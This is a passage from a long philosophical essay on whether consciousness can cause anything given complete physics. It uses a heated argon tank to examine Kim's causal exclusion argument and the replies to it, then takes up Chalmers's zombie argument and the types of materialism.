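In 2021 a group working under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy reported a search for the faint radiation that charged particles should emit if gravity causes collapse. They found less than the simplest version of the theory predicts, but versions that predict less radiation, or none, remain possible. Kent reports that experiments have also constrained the most studied models of spontaneous collapse, which don't involve consciousness, and he now thinks those models are very likely wrong.

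In 2024, researchers found that rats took about a minute longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic if they had first received a drug that binds to microtubules. This suggests that microtubules are involved in anaesthesia, but it is weak evidence for quantum collapse, since the drug could work through ordinary chemistry.

### What it would take to run the program

The direct test would be to simulate a person and observe the simulation's behaviour, but nobody can do that. A brain contains about 10²⁶ atoms, which is consistent with Carroll's figure of 10²⁷ particles because each atom contains several. An exact quantum description needs a number for every combination of states the particles could be in. For n particles with two states each, that is 2ⁿ numbers, which is about 10¹⁵ for 50 particles and more than the number of atoms in the observable universe for 300. A quantum computer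 could avoid this growth because it would need only about as many basic units as there are particles, but simulating a brain would still take at least 10²⁶ units.

Rahman's classical method needs far less computation, because the number of calculations grows roughly in proportion to the number of atoms, but it would still be far too slow. At two femtoseconds a step, simulating one second of Anna's life takes 5 × 10¹⁴ steps, or 5 × 10⁴⁰ updates of single atoms. A computer that made 10¹⁸ updates a second, more than any existing machine could manage, would need over 100,000 times the age of the universe. The usual version of the method also cannot simulate chemical bonds forming or breaking, which happens constantly in a brain.

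Actual brain simulations therefore work at a much higher level. In 2025, the Allen Institute in Seattle, the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo and their partners ran one of the most detailed, a simulation of a whole mouse cortex, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Their model had about nine million neurons and 26 billion connections. It divided each neuron into small compartments and calculated the voltage in each from the currents flowing through the cell's membrane. These compartments were the smallest things it tracked, and each contains billions of atoms or more.

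Success at this level would not confirm the premise, because modellers adjust the equations for a neuron until they match recordings from real neurons. If some unknown law affected real neurons, the adjusted equations could include its effects without anyone noticing. A failure would most likely be due to a wrong connection or a missing chemical, so it would not refute the premise. To test the premise, researchers would have to use the known laws alone to calculate what a piece of living brain should do, then check whether its actual behaviour differs in a way that errors in the starting data could not explain.

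## Whether a property left out of the calculation can still cause anything

If known physics would reproduce Anna's behaviour, a program could predict what she says without a variable for consciousness. Stephen's first instinct was that a property the program can leave out only describes Anna and does not affect her, which would reduce answer (c) to answer (a).

People use the word "epiphenomenal" for two different claims. A property is epiphenomenal in the weak sense if one can predict everything that happens without it, and in the strong sense if nothing happens because of it. Temperature in a constant-energy simulation is epiphenomenal in the weak sense. Huxley thought consciousness was epiphenomenal in the strong sense.

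The weak sense does not imply the strong one. Take a simulated liquid of 864 identical atoms with no overall drift. Its centre of mass stays put, so the position of the last atom follows from the positions of the other 863. A program could move those 863 and fill in the last one by subtraction, without ever calculating how fast it was going. Yet the speed of that atom obviously has effects, since it carries the atom into its neighbours. (The converse fails too. A falling barometer helps people predict a storm and does nothing to bring it on.)

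So Stephen's worry needs a further argument to show that if nobody needs a property for the calculation, the property does nothing. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim gave the best-known argument for this.

### The tank

A sealed, rigid tank holds argon at 300 K and 1 atmosphere. A heater starts heating the gas toward 600 K. Because the volume and the amount of gas stay the same, the pressure rises in proportion to the temperature and would reach 2 atmospheres at 600 K. But the tank has a valve that bursts at 1.8 atmospheres, which the gas reaches at 540 K.

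Each litre of the tank contains about 2.4 × 10²² atoms, which could be moving in an enormous number of ways at any given temperature. The valve bursts whichever of these microscopic states the gas is in.

Block (2003), in *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?*, points out that when someone heats a closed gas, there is a finite probability that its pressure will fall, through a coincidence in how the particles are moving. But at 600 K about 3 × 10²⁰ atoms strike each square centimetre of the valve every millisecond, and chance changes their combined push by less than one part in ten billion. Saving the valve would require a change of one tenth, so this possibility is negligible.

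Almost anyone would say the valve burst because the gas got hot. A microphysical simulation that included the valve's atoms would predict the burst without using temperature as a variable.

### Kim's argument

Kim was arguing against people who think that mental properties depend entirely on physical ones without being identical to them. Applied to a pain and a wince, his argument has five premises:

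1. The pain is not identical with any physical property of the brain.
2. The pain supervenes on the brain's physical state.
3. The wince has a sufficient physical cause (this is causal closure).
4. No event has more than one sufficient cause at a given time, unless it is overdetermined, as a death is when two gunmen hit the same man at the same instant.
5. The wince is not overdetermined.

It follows that the pain does not cause the wince, because the brain state has already caused it. The fourth premise is the exclusion principle, and the resulting difficulty is called the causal exclusion problem. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* describes it as the principal weapon against this kind of physicalist account of mental causation.

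Kim also argues that the pain cannot cause other mental states, such as a wish for aspirin. The wish supervenes on a later brain state, so the pain can cause the wish only by causing that brain state. But the earlier brain state was already sufficient for the later one, so the pain is redundant.

The same argument can be made about the tank. The gas's temperature supervenes on its exact microscopic state but is not identical with it, because other states have the same temperature. The exact state, together with the state of the valve, is sufficient for the burst. If nothing can have two sufficient causes without overdetermination, and the burst isn't overdetermined, then the gas's temperature did not cause the valve to burst.

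Kim's argument was not about temperature, but it applies to temperature too if "physical" in the third premise is changed to "microphysical", since temperature is already physical. Nothing else in the argument depends on the property being mental. So either temperature causes nothing, which is hard to believe, or at least one premise is false of the tank.

The exclusion principle is the most obvious premise to doubt. Kim argues for it by saying that if the brain state does all the causal work, none is left for the pain. Block replies that causal work at different levels doesn't add up this way. Suppose that by one law hot gas in a rigid tank bursts valves, and that another law determines what these particular atoms will do. Each law may specify a sufficient cause without the two causes together doing 200% of the work. Similarly, a physicist who lists the kinetic energy of every atom and then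 gives the total has not found twice as much energy.

In a 1991 passage reproduced in the lecture notes *Kim on Causal Exclusion 2*, Kim called it absurd that mental and physical causes, each sufficient on its own, should overdetermine behaviour. He later argued that if the pain was sufficient by itself, it would still have produced the wince had the physical cause been absent and everything else been as similar as possible. A physical event would then have occurred with no physical cause.

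The test gives the wrong result for the tank. If the gas had not been in that exact state, it would most likely have been in a slightly different one at the same temperature, and the valve would still have burst from a physical cause. In Block's example, Cain would still have strangled Abel if both men had eaten food made of different molecules for the previous ten years, though Cain's hands would have contained different molecules. The two gunmen are a poor comparison because either could have missed, whereas the gas could not have been in the same exact state and had a different temperature.

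### Causes draining away

Block also argues that the exclusion principle must be false, whatever is wrong with the reasoning behind it. If pain causes nothing because the brain state already produces its supposed effects, then by the same logic the brain state causes nothing because its chemistry already produces them, and so on down through the atoms to the particles inside them. Only the lowest level of physics would cause anything.

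Block regards it as an open question whether matter divides for ever, with different properties at each level. If it does, and the properties at each level lose their causal power to those at the level below, then nothing causes anything. He imagines a lawyer for tobacco and asbestos companies who argues that his clients owe no damages, because physicists haven't settled whether there is a bottom level and so nobody knows whether cancer ever causes death. The court should reject this argument, because we know that some things cause others even though we don't know whether there is a bottom level.

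This seems decisive against a general exclusion principle, and it fits what Carroll says about the Core Theory. That theory works at everyday energies whatever lies underneath it, so physicists can know what electrons do in a valve without knowing whether electrons are fundamental. If exclusion held at every level, finding smaller parts inside electrons would force physicists to withdraw the claim that electrons cause anything.

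Kim tried to use identities to stop causal power from draining down to ever lower levels. If being water just is being made of H₂O molecules, then whatever the molecules do, the water does, so the two don't compete as causes. In Block's account of Kim's view, causal power drains from a property to its physical basis only where the two are distinct. It therefore drains from mental properties to physiological ones but no further, because physiological properties are identical with arrangements of smaller parts. Kim defended the argument again in *Blocking Causal Drainage and Other Maintenance Chores with Mental Causation* (2003), where he insisted that he had designed it as an objection to one particular view of the mind.

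### Is temperature identical with its physical basis?

If Kim's reply works, the tank's temperature can cause things too. The temperature of the argon is the average kinetic energy of its atoms, expressed in different units. At 600 K, that energy is about 1.2 × 10⁻²⁰ joules per atom. Average kinetic energy is an ordinary mechanical property, so on this reply the argument's first premise is false of temperature and the argument doesn't apply to it.

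Block objects that temperature has one physical basis in a gas and apparently others in a solid, a plasma and a vacuum filled with radiation, so it can't be identical with any one of them. Kim's standard answer in such cases was to split the property up, which here would give temperature-in-gases, temperature-in-solids and so on, much as the word "jade" turned out to cover two different minerals. Block thinks this splits things that belong together. A diamond and a piece of glass are rigid for different reasons, but their rigidity plays the same part in the same laws of motion.

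We can grant Kim's point for the tank, because it contains only gas. But splitting doesn't remove a worse difficulty. Even in one gas, the average kinetic energy is not the same thing as the exact state, since countless exact states share that average. Someone who takes the exclusion principle seriously can therefore ask why the exact state doesn't exclude the average as a cause.

Kim needs a principle about particular occasions, and he stated one in 1992. The lecture notes *Causal Inheritance2* quote his principle that when a physical property realises a mental one, that instance of the mental property has exactly the causal powers of the physical one. Likewise, the heat in a tank on a particular afternoon is nothing more than the motion of its atoms, so if the atoms burst the valve, the heat does too.

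That gives temperature a share in the effect, but it doesn't show that the gas burst the valve *by being hot*. Block borrows an example from the philosopher Fred Dretske, in which a singer breaks a glass by shrieking "Peace and quiet". The same sound has a pitch and a meaning, but its meaning had nothing to do with breaking the glass. A defender of answer (c) doesn't want consciousness to be like the meaning of the shriek, so it isn't enough for the pain and the brain state to be one event. The remaining replies are attempts to explain what makes a property of the cause matter.

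### The right amount of detail

Stephen Yablo proposed in 1992 that a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning that it should include enough to bring the effect about and leave out what makes no difference. In his example, a pigeon trained to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet triangle. The triangle's being scarlet was sufficient for the peck, but the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson one, so the triangle's being red is the better candidate for the cause. Scarlet doesn't compete with red, because being scarlet is a way of being red.

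Like scarlet, the exact microscopic state of the gas in the tank is too specific. It includes six numbers for each of the 2.4 × 10²² atoms in every litre, and the valve would still have burst if nearly all of those numbers had been different. The temperature is a much better candidate, but 600 K is also too specific, since 580 K would have been enough. "At or above 540 K" is better, and "at or above 1.8 atmospheres" is better still, because someone could have burst the valve at 300 K by pumping in more argon. So proportionality favours a macroscopic property, the pressure, over both the temperature and the microscopic state.

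A sceptic can say that proportionality identifies the most useful explanation, but that the atoms are the cause either way. Proportionality is also harder to apply to pain. Anyone who knows what scarlet is can tell that a scarlet thing is red, but nobody can yet tell from a description of a brain state that having it is one way of being in pain.

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit agree with the sceptic that the atoms do the pushing. On their account, the temperature "programs for" the result, meaning that it ensures that some atoms or other will do the pushing. Their example, which is very like the tank, is a closed glass flask that cracks when the water inside it boils. Some particular molecule broke the first bond in the glass, but if that one hadn't, another would have.

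*The Program Model, Difference-makers, and the Exclusion Problem* gives a more exact definition. A higher-level property programs for an effect if its actual realiser produces the effect and any other possible realiser would have done so too. It *makes a difference* if its absence also programs for the absence of the effect. Leaving aside the freak states, being at 600 K programs for the burst, but it doesn't make a difference, because a gas that isn't at 600 K may be at 580 K, which is still hot enough for the burst. Being at or above 540 K both programs for the burst and makes a difference to it, provided that nobody adds or removes any gas.

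On the program model, Anna's pain is relevant to her wince because, given the pain, some set of nerve cells or other was going to produce one. The model doesn't imply that the pain itself produced anything. That is enough if one only wants pain to be relevant to behavior. Anyone who wants the pain itself to produce the wince will be dissatisfied, but they would have to be dissatisfied with the model's account of the heat in the tank too.

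### Changing the temperature to see what happens

On James Woodward's interventionist account, one thing causes another, roughly, if changing the first would change the second, provided that whatever changes the first can affect the second only through it. A cause therefore need not push anything, and temperature counts as one. Turning on the heater raises the temperature and bursts the valve, which would otherwise hold. In a simulation, one could instead multiply every atom's velocity by √2, which raises the typical speed from about 433 metres a second to 612 and the temperature from 300 K to 600 K.

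In 2009 Christian List and Peter Menzies used a version of this idea to reverse the exclusion argument. They said that a cause has to make a difference, meaning that the effect happens with it and doesn't happen without it. The exact state of the gas fails this test, because without it the gas would have been in a neighbouring state and the valve would still have burst. The temperature passes if it is described broadly enough, so here the higher-level property excludes the lower-level one. If the tank had a trigger that responded only to one precise arrangement of atoms, the lower-level property would exclude the higher-level one. List and Menzies therefore hold that the level of the cause has to be determined case by case.

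Denying that the motion of the atoms burst the valve sounds odd. Woodward's more lenient test allows the microscopic state to be a cause, because *some* changes to it, such as slowing all the atoms down, would have kept the valve from bursting. The temperature can also be a cause on his account.

Michael Baumgartner raised a problem for this use of the test. To test whether a drug works, one has to hold fixed the other things that might cure the patient. By the same reasoning, to test whether temperature bursts the valve, one should change the temperature while holding the microscopic state fixed, which is impossible. Woodward answered that one should hold fixed only what could have varied independently of the thing one is testing. The gas can't get hotter while its atoms stay as they are, so the lack of such an experiment doesn't count against temperature being a cause.

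The interventionist's reply is convincing for temperature, but it works for pain only if pain, like heat, cannot vary while the particles stay the same. Property dualists reject that premise. They think Anna's brain could have been exactly as it is without her pain if the laws linking brains to experiences had been different. On their view, it makes sense to hold the brain fixed and take away the pain, and if physics is closed, Anna still winces. Answer (c) includes the premise, so its defenders can use this reply, but they can't use it to persuade a dualist.

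### "Temperature is only a shorthand"

A commenter in another LessWrong thread argued that temperature doesn't cause anything, even in an ideal gas. An atom's momentum has an effect when the atom hits another. One can calculate any number of other quantities from momenta, such as the square of atom A's momentum minus the square root of atom B's, but nobody thinks that this quantity has any effect. According to the commenter, temperature is the same kind of quantity, and saying that it caused something is shorthand for what the atoms did. If mental states are shorthand in the same way, they don't cause anything either.

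If someone fixes the tank's temperature at 600 K, the valve bursts. If they instead fix the odd combination of A and B, at any value, the valve may hold or burst depending on the other atoms. Temperature therefore passes the tests of Yablo, of Jackson and Pettit, and of Woodward, and the odd combination fails all of them. Both quantities are built out of momenta, so that can't be what disqualifies the odd combination.

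If the commenter insists that only fundamental properties cause anything, Block's problem of causal powers draining away to lower levels returns, and the momentum of an argon atom might not cause anything either, since the atom has parts. Another participant gave the example of interest rates, which cause inflation to fall although both are shorthand for a great deal of physical detail. Temperature also seems to be shorthand in a calculation, but that doesn't mean the heat of the gas caused nothing.

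### Kim's exception for feelings

Kim himself eventually treated temperature and feelings differently. He thought a property keeps its effects if we can reduce it by its causal role, which takes three steps. First, we define the property by what causes it and what it does. Temperature, for example, is the magnitude that rises when a heater is on, makes mercury expand and raises the pressure in a sealed tank. Second, we find what plays this role in the system at hand, which in argon is the average kinetic energy of the atoms. Third, we explain how it plays that role. After these steps, no separate property remains for the atoms to exclude as a cause.

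Kim thought that the same could be done for beliefs and intentions, but not for felt qualities. According to Block, he already held in 1998 that thought can be analysed by its causal role and that pain cannot, and that pain therefore has no effects of its own. By 2005 Kim had limited this claim, accepting that the *differences* between experiences have a causal role, because a driver has to tell red lights from green ones. But a driver whose experiences of red and green had been swapped since birth would stop at the same lights, so on this view what red is like has no effects beyond those of its being different from green.

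This is the most serious problem for answer (c) in the debate, because Kim accepts nearly everything its supporters say about temperature. He thinks the comparison fails over causation, because heat keeps its effects by being nothing more than whatever plays its role, while pain is something more than that.

One can resist this conclusion by giving up the exclusion principle, as Block does. He accepts that the mental supervenes on the physical, and he too doubts that an analysis by causal role can capture consciousness, but he sees no reason to conclude that pain causes nothing. Giving up the principle seems the better course for anyone who already thinks that the physical facts determine the pain, because the principle fails so badly in the case of the tank.

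### Talking about consciousness

A more direct reason to think that consciousness has effects is that people talk about it. Yudkowsky asks the reader to concentrate on being aware, notice the thought "I am aware that I am aware", and then say it out loud. The thought reliably occurs when the reader notices their awareness, so when they say it, their awareness appears to have caused their lips to move.

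He compares consciousness with a black box that aliens leave as a gift. The owner prods it, gets no reaction and decides that it has no effects. But the owner can see the box, so it must at least reflect or absorb light. If it truly had no effects, nobody could thank the aliens for it. (They left a second box of that kind in the living room, as a joke.)

Epiphenomenalists hold that consciousness has no physical effects, so they have to say that something else makes people talk about it. Chalmers accepts that his zombie twin would write the same book for the same physical reasons, and that his own claims can therefore be explained without his consciousness. Yudkowsky finds this incredible because it requires the experience, an unrelated physical process that makes philosophers describe the experience, and laws that happen to make the description correct. He argues that each extra assumption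 makes the theory less probable, and that Descartes's dualism and physicalism are both more probable because they are simpler.

A thermometer in the tank illustrates the complaint. It reads 600 K because the gas is hot. If someone said instead that a separate mechanism, unaffected by the heat, always produced the right reading, we would want to know why the reading matched the temperature.

Richard Chappell had four replies in the thread:

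- Yudkowsky had shown that the zombie world is strange, but he hadn't found a contradiction in it.
- The law that matches experiences to brain states is no more a miracle than the values of the physical constants, which also could have been different.
- A zombie doesn't draw false conclusions about consciousness, because it doesn't conclude anything. Without experience its words mean nothing, like a copy of Chalmers's book typed by monkeys.
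- It counts against a belief that its object didn't cause it only if knowledge requires a causal link, which Chappell denies.

The first reply is correct, but it doesn't answer the argument from probability. In response to the second, another commenter said that people do demand an explanation for why the physical constants suit life so well. The usual explanation is that there are many universes and observers find themselves only in the suitable ones. This wouldn't explain well-matched experiences, since people with badly matched experiences could still exist to observe them. A law guarantees the match once it is in place, but it is surprising that, of all the possible laws, we got one that makes people's physically caused remarks about their feelings true.

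A commenter called Cyan objected to the third reply, arguing that the monkeys' book means something only because a reader has searched through a lot of gibberish to find it. Nobody sifted the zombie's output, yet its book could convince people, which a chirping bird could never do. Chappell's reply works only for those who already think that meaning requires experience.

Chalmers's defence is close to the fourth reply. He says that having a red experience justifies the belief that one is having it, without any causal link. Even if that's right, it doesn't explain why anyone types sentences about the experience. Yudkowsky points out that Chalmers published this defence in a physical book, and that his zombie twin would have written the same one.

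### Would beings without experience talk the same way?

Yudkowsky's argument assumes that creatures without experience would be very unlikely to talk about it as we do. The blog post *P-Zombies Would Report Qualia* disputes this ("qualia" are the felt qualities of experiences). It starts with creatures that have all human abilities but no experience, and tries to work out what they would say, without assuming that they claim to have experience.

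Like us, they could report only some of what goes on in them. They would miss the repeated word in "Paris in the the springtime", because the part of them that produces speech receives a corrected version of the phrase. They would say a rose was red, but if asked how they knew, they couldn't mention the pigments in their eyes, which most of them have never heard of. They also couldn't describe their answer as only a movement of their mouths, since they can tell speaking from a spasm.

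They would have to say that they had received some sort of picture. It couldn't be a description in words, because they can draw the rose with the right number of petals and the right bend in the stem. The colours couldn't arrive as numbers either, because a person can't tell within a tenth of a second what a grid of numerical colour codes depicts, but can do so with a far larger visual scene. So each point would have to come with an immediate, unanalysable sense of being a certain colour, which is more or less how people describe the redness of red.

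If this is right, the talk is weaker evidence for experience than Yudkowsky supposed. The post doesn't claim that this removes every objection to epiphenomenalism, because on that view it would still be a baffling coincidence that we both report experiences and have them. The argument is also compatible with answer (c). The immediate sense of colour, which the creatures need in order to speak as they do, might be the experience itself, so that they never lacked it. The argument can't settle whether this is so, because it begins by stipulating that the experience is missing.

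Answer (c) avoids the coincidence, but it requires a complete microphysical account to be compatible with causes it doesn't mention, as an account of the atoms in the tank is compatible with the heat. On Nick's view as much as on Chalmers's, someone who traces Anna's words back through her nerves to the particles in her brain will find only particles at every step. If she says "it hurts" because it hurts, then her pain must be one of those unmentioned causes. One commenter made the same point about purposes. The laws that govern quarks don't include the aim of seeing how people will respond, yet people post comments with that aim.

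## Whether a physical duplicate could lack temperature, or consciousness

The interventionist defence of pain as a cause works only if nobody could take away Anna's pain while leaving every particle of her brain as it was. Answer (c) includes this as a premise. Stephen didn't argue for it, but the corresponding claims in his two examples are plainly true. No physical duplicate of our world could lack temperature, and no universe of five things could lack "fiveness".

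Fiveness is the easier case to check. We can describe a universe of a, b, c, d and e by saying that no two of them are the same thing (which takes ten statements, one for each pair) and that nothing else exists. The number five never appears in this description, but accepting the description while denying that there are five things is a contradiction.

A physical duplicate without temperature is harder to imagine. An exact copy of Rahman's 864 argon atoms, with every velocity the same, would have the same total kinetic energy, so the formula would again give 94.4 K. Making the copy colder would require slowing some of the atoms, and then it wouldn't be a copy. But this argument only convinces people who know how temperature is related to the motion of atoms. An eighteenth-century chemist who thought heat was a fluid called caloric could have imagined the same atoms with the fluid drained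 off and seen no contradiction.

Stephen attributed the difference to understanding, and suggested in effect that we are now in the same position with consciousness as the chemist. If we understood consciousness, a world just like ours but without it might seem as silly as five things without fiveness.

### Deducing temperature from the motion of atoms

The chemist lacked a deduction, and Kim's analysis of temperature by its causal role shows how to get one. We have to check that the average kinetic energy of the atoms plays that role.

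Take the flow of energy between two gases that touch. Suppose an atom of mass m₁ and kinetic energy E₁ hits an atom of mass m₂ and kinetic energy E₂. If they were moving in random directions and bounce off in random directions, then on average the first atom gives the second

2m₁m₂ / (m₁ + m₂)² × (E₁ − E₂)

An argon atom is about ten times as heavy as a helium atom, so a collision between them transfers on average about 17% of the difference in their energies. The average transfer is from the atom with more energy to the one with less, whatever their masses. A full calculation would allow for fast atoms colliding more often, but if each gas has settled down, the flow still stops when the average energies are equal. So average kinetic energy, like temperature, determines which way energy flows between two gases in contact, and the formula for pressure shows that it also determines the pressure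 in a sealed tank, as temperature does.

In *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers lists what a theory of heat has to explain: how heat expands metals, starts fires and passes from one substance to another, and why hot things feel hot. Everything on the list except the feeling is something heat does. Any world physically identical to ours will contain things that do the same, so a physical duplicate can't lack temperature. Physicists could reasonably leave the feeling for a theory of consciousness to explain.

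Philosophers say that the microphysical facts about the gas *a priori entail* its temperature, meaning that someone who knew those facts and understood the word "temperature" could work out the temperature by reasoning alone. A weaker relation is *necessitation*, where the microphysical facts couldn't hold without the gas having that temperature, whether or not anyone could work it out. Much of the debate about zombies is over whether the physical facts could necessitate consciousness without a priori entailing it.

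### Why consciousness might resist the same treatment

Chalmers thinks that truths about consciousness can never be deduced from physics in this way. Physics describes structure and dynamics, meaning where things are, what quantities they have, and how these change. One can deduce surprising facts from such a description, including all of chemistry and biology, but they are always further facts about structure and dynamics. He argues that truths about what an experience is like are not. One can explain how Anna's brain detects damage, pulls her hand away and produces the words "it hurts", and still ask why any of this comes with a feeling.

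He illustrates the gap with Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. It seems that she doesn't know what it is like to see red and couldn't work it out from what she knows. She could, however, work out the temperature of a tank of argon from the physical facts about it.

Other materialists have made comparisons like Stephen's. The philosopher Daniel Dennett imagines a vitalist (someone who thinks that living things need a special nonphysical ingredient) who insists that a "hard problem" of life will remain even after biology has explained growth, reproduction and everything else that organisms do. Dennett thinks biologists would be right to ignore this vitalist. Chalmers replies that real vitalists hardly ever said this. They doubted that mere matter could grow and reproduce, so once biologists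 showed how it does, the vitalists had no further question. The philosopher C. D. Broad was a vitalist, but he thought that being alive just meant behaving in certain ways, whereas he didn't think the same of being conscious.

The reply applies to the chemist and his caloric too. He was wrong about what heat was made of, but he already thought of heat as whatever melts ice and makes mercury expand, so a theory that explained those things would have explained heat as he understood it. People don't ordinarily think of pain as just whatever makes us wince. Stephen's examples show what it would be like to understand consciousness as well as we understand temperature, but they aren't evidence that we can.

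### The conceivability argument

Chalmers uses the gap to argue against materialism (here synonymous with physicalism). Let P be all the microphysical truths about the world and Q be a truth about experience, such as that Anna is in pain.

1. It is conceivable that P is true and Q is false.
2. If this is conceivable, it is metaphysically possible: the world could have been that way, perhaps under different laws of nature.
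3. If it is possible, materialism is false.
4. So materialism is false.

If Q is instead the truth that Rahman's argon is at 94.4 K, the argument's first premise is false, because anyone who thinks it through will find a contradiction.

Hardly anyone disputes the third premise, and the argument requires only that zombies be logically possible, not that any exist. *Are Zombies Logically Possible?* compares the worry that our neighbours might be zombies to the worry that the world might have begun five minutes ago. On its account, both are logically possible, and we know that both are false. The paper proposes that a property is "radically non-physical" if something has it in our world but lacks it in some physically identical world. The test compares whole worlds because otherwise it would wrongly count being money as radically non-physical. A perfect copy of a Canadian dollar coin might not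 be money if no mint had issued it, but it would be money if the mint and the country were copied too. By this test, temperature is clearly not radically non-physical, but consciousness is if the first two premises are true.

The first premise depends on what counts as conceiving something. Yudkowsky points out that failing to notice a contradiction doesn't show that there isn't one. Someone who has checked only 3, 5 and 7 may find it conceivable that all odd numbers are prime, although 9 is not. With enough statements, checking whether they are consistent can be beyond any practical computer. Richard Chappell replied in the thread that Yudkowsky was talking about what is *apparently* conceivable, whereas defenders of the argument mean what would still seem coherent after ideal reflection. This meaning makes the second premise more plausible, but it makes the first much harder to know, because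 nobody has reflected ideally on all the microphysical truths.

In 1999 the philosopher Robert Kirk tried to show that the idea of a zombie is contradictory. He imagined a zombie who suddenly acquires experience. Nothing nonphysical can affect a zombie, he argued, so the experience doesn't affect him, and he hasn't become conscious after all. *Are Zombies Logically Possible?* replies that the zombie has been affected, because he has gained a property he lacked before, even if none of his atoms moves differently. Insisting that every effect is physical assumes that physicalism is true. Kirk also tried to show that the zombie couldn't notice his new experience, and that if we were zombies with experience added, we couldn't notice ours. This is close to Yudkowsky's argument from the way people talk about consciousness. It makes a certain kind of zombie hard to believe in, but it doesn't produce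 a contradiction like the one that comes from adding up the kinetic energies in a supposedly colder copy of the argon.

The second premise faces a well-known kind of counterexample. Before chemists had analysed water, people could conceive that it wasn't H₂O, but on the usual view water couldn't have been anything else. So it seems that people can conceive of impossible things. Chalmers replies that these people were imagining something possible, that the clear liquid in the lakes was some other chemical, call it XYZ. Their only mistake was to call XYZ "water". He doesn't think one can redescribe zombies in this way, because anything that felt just like pain would be pain.

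Chalmers's zombie argument leaves open the possibility that the zombie world matches ours in everything physics describes but differs in the inner nature of matter, which physics might not describe. In that case, the argument would refute materialism as most people understand it, but not every view on which matter produces consciousness. In *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*, Chalmers places the argument among several that start from a gap in what we can know and infer a gap in the world.

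### Can we deduce even ordinary things from physics?

All of this assumes that consciousness is an exception to the rule that scientific reductions are a priori. Block and Stalnaker (1999), in *Conceptual Analysis, Dualism, and the Explanatory Gap*, deny that ordinary reductions are a priori. They argue in part that nobody can define "water" in microphysical terms, or in any other terms that would let us deduce the truths about water from the truths about particles.

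They think that scientists accept such identities because they explain things well. If heat is the motion of molecules, and boiling is a certain change in that motion, we can explain why heating water makes it boil. If heat only *accompanied* the motion, we would have explained only why something that accompanies heating leads to something that accompanies boiling. The identity is simpler and explains more, so we accept it. But this is a judgement about which theory is best, and it doesn't follow from the meaning of "heat".

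Chalmers and Jackson reply in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation* (2001) that the deduction doesn't require a definition. Philosophers have never agreed on a definition of knowledge, but given a detailed enough description of a case, they can usually tell whether the person in it knows something. Likewise, someone who had all the facts about the molecules, including which ones fill the lakes and fall as rain, could work out where the water was.

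Temperature is a favourable case for Chalmers and Jackson, since physicists explicitly define it in terms of entropy. Block and Stalnaker could answer that nobody knew from the word alone that this was the right definition, and that physicists had to check it against thermometers. But suppose somebody followed the calculation about colliding atoms and agreed that average kinetic energy does everything that temperature does in a gas. If he then asked whether it was *really* temperature or just something that always goes along with temperature, it would be hard to see what he was asking. Chalmers and Jackson seem to be right, at least about temperature.

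Polger points out in *H2O, ‘Water’, and Transparent Reduction* that the answer matters because some versions of the argument against physicalism rely on a contrast with cases like water. If Block and Stalnaker are right, nobody can deduce temperature from the microphysics by reasoning alone, yet nobody concludes that temperature is nonphysical, so failing to deduce consciousness would not show that it is special. But this defence of physicalism would undermine Stephen's explanation of why a world without temperature is nonsense. Such a world would be impossible but not incoherent, and thinking about the atoms would reveal what was wrong with it only with a further judgement about which theory was best.

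### Two materialist replies, and which one is Stephen's

Chalmers sorts materialists by which premise they reject. A *type-A* materialist rejects the first and says that zombies aren't conceivable once one thinks clearly. On this view, explaining everything that Anna's brain does leaves nothing about her consciousness unexplained.

Reducing Suffering, a website that defends the type-A view, compares consciousness to a car. A child learns that a car is a thing that moves, makes a noise and has seat belts, and finds out only years later that it consists of atoms. Somebody who knew how atoms behave could discover this connection without examining a car, by simulating atoms in many arrangements, some of which would drive around with people strapped inside. The website argues that one could find consciousness in a simulation in the same way, because the word refers only to certain things that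 a system does.

Some type-A materialists say instead that consciousness doesn't exist. They mean that nothing has the extra quality other philosophers have in mind, and they agree with other type-A materialists about what the brain does. Chalmers treats the difference as one of wording. He objects that both groups deny something obvious, that there is more to explain about pain than what it makes people do. He concedes that the debate usually comes down to intuition at a certain point, but he thinks the intuition is so strong and widely shared that only an exceptionally good argument could overturn it.

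A *type-B* materialist accepts that zombies are conceivable but denies that they are possible. In the standard form of this view, which Papineau gives in *What Exactly is the Explanatory Gap*, pain might turn out to be the firing of certain nerve fibres. Scientists would have to discover this, because nobody could work it out from the meaning of "pain". If pain *is* that firing, then a duplicate of Anna with the same fibres firing has the same pain, even if we can imagine the duplicate without it.

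Chalmers objects that other identities can be deduced from the physical facts. Given all those facts, Mary could deduce from her room that water is H₂O, but not that pain is the firing of nerve fibres. The type-B materialist therefore has to accept the link between pain and nerve firing as a basic, unexplained fact. Everywhere else in science, basic links of that kind are laws of nature, and laws connect different things. Chalmers thinks that calling this link an identity assumes what the materialist needs to show.

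Type-B materialists reply that an identity doesn't need explaining. People may ask how we know that Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens, but nobody asks why he was. This is a fair answer to the demand for an explanation, but it doesn't answer the objection that consciousness can't be deduced from physical facts, because someone with enough facts about Twain's life could deduce that both names were his. Many type-B materialists therefore say that the difficulty in deducing consciousness comes from the peculiar way we think about our own experiences.

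Stephen's suggestion doesn't quite fit either camp. Chalmers has a third label, type C, for the view that zombies are conceivable now but wouldn't be if we understood consciousness. The philosopher Thomas Nagel suggested that we may be like the ancient Greeks, who couldn't have understood how matter could be energy. Chalmers thinks type C can't last as a separate position, because its supporters have to say what the new understanding would consist of. If that understanding would show that explaining what the brain does explains everything, he counts the view as type A.

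Both of Stephen's examples fit type-A materialism. Five things have fiveness because of what "five" means, and the argon has its temperature because of what temperature does. So he was suggesting that this view might be true, and that we can't yet see why.

A type-B materialist could accept Nick's own sentence, since they could agree that "consciousness" refers to some complex physical property. The eight premises of answer (c) are stricter, since one of them is that somebody could in principle work out from the record of a simulation that the person was conscious. A type-B materialist would expect the record to be insufficient unless the reader already knew which physical property consciousness is.

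Stephen may be right. The chemist could imagine atoms without heat, but that was evidence only about the chemist, not about heat. Still, a materialist who relies on future understanding has to accept that so far we can deduce temperature from physical facts but not consciousness.

### Do zombies make consciousness epiphenomenal?

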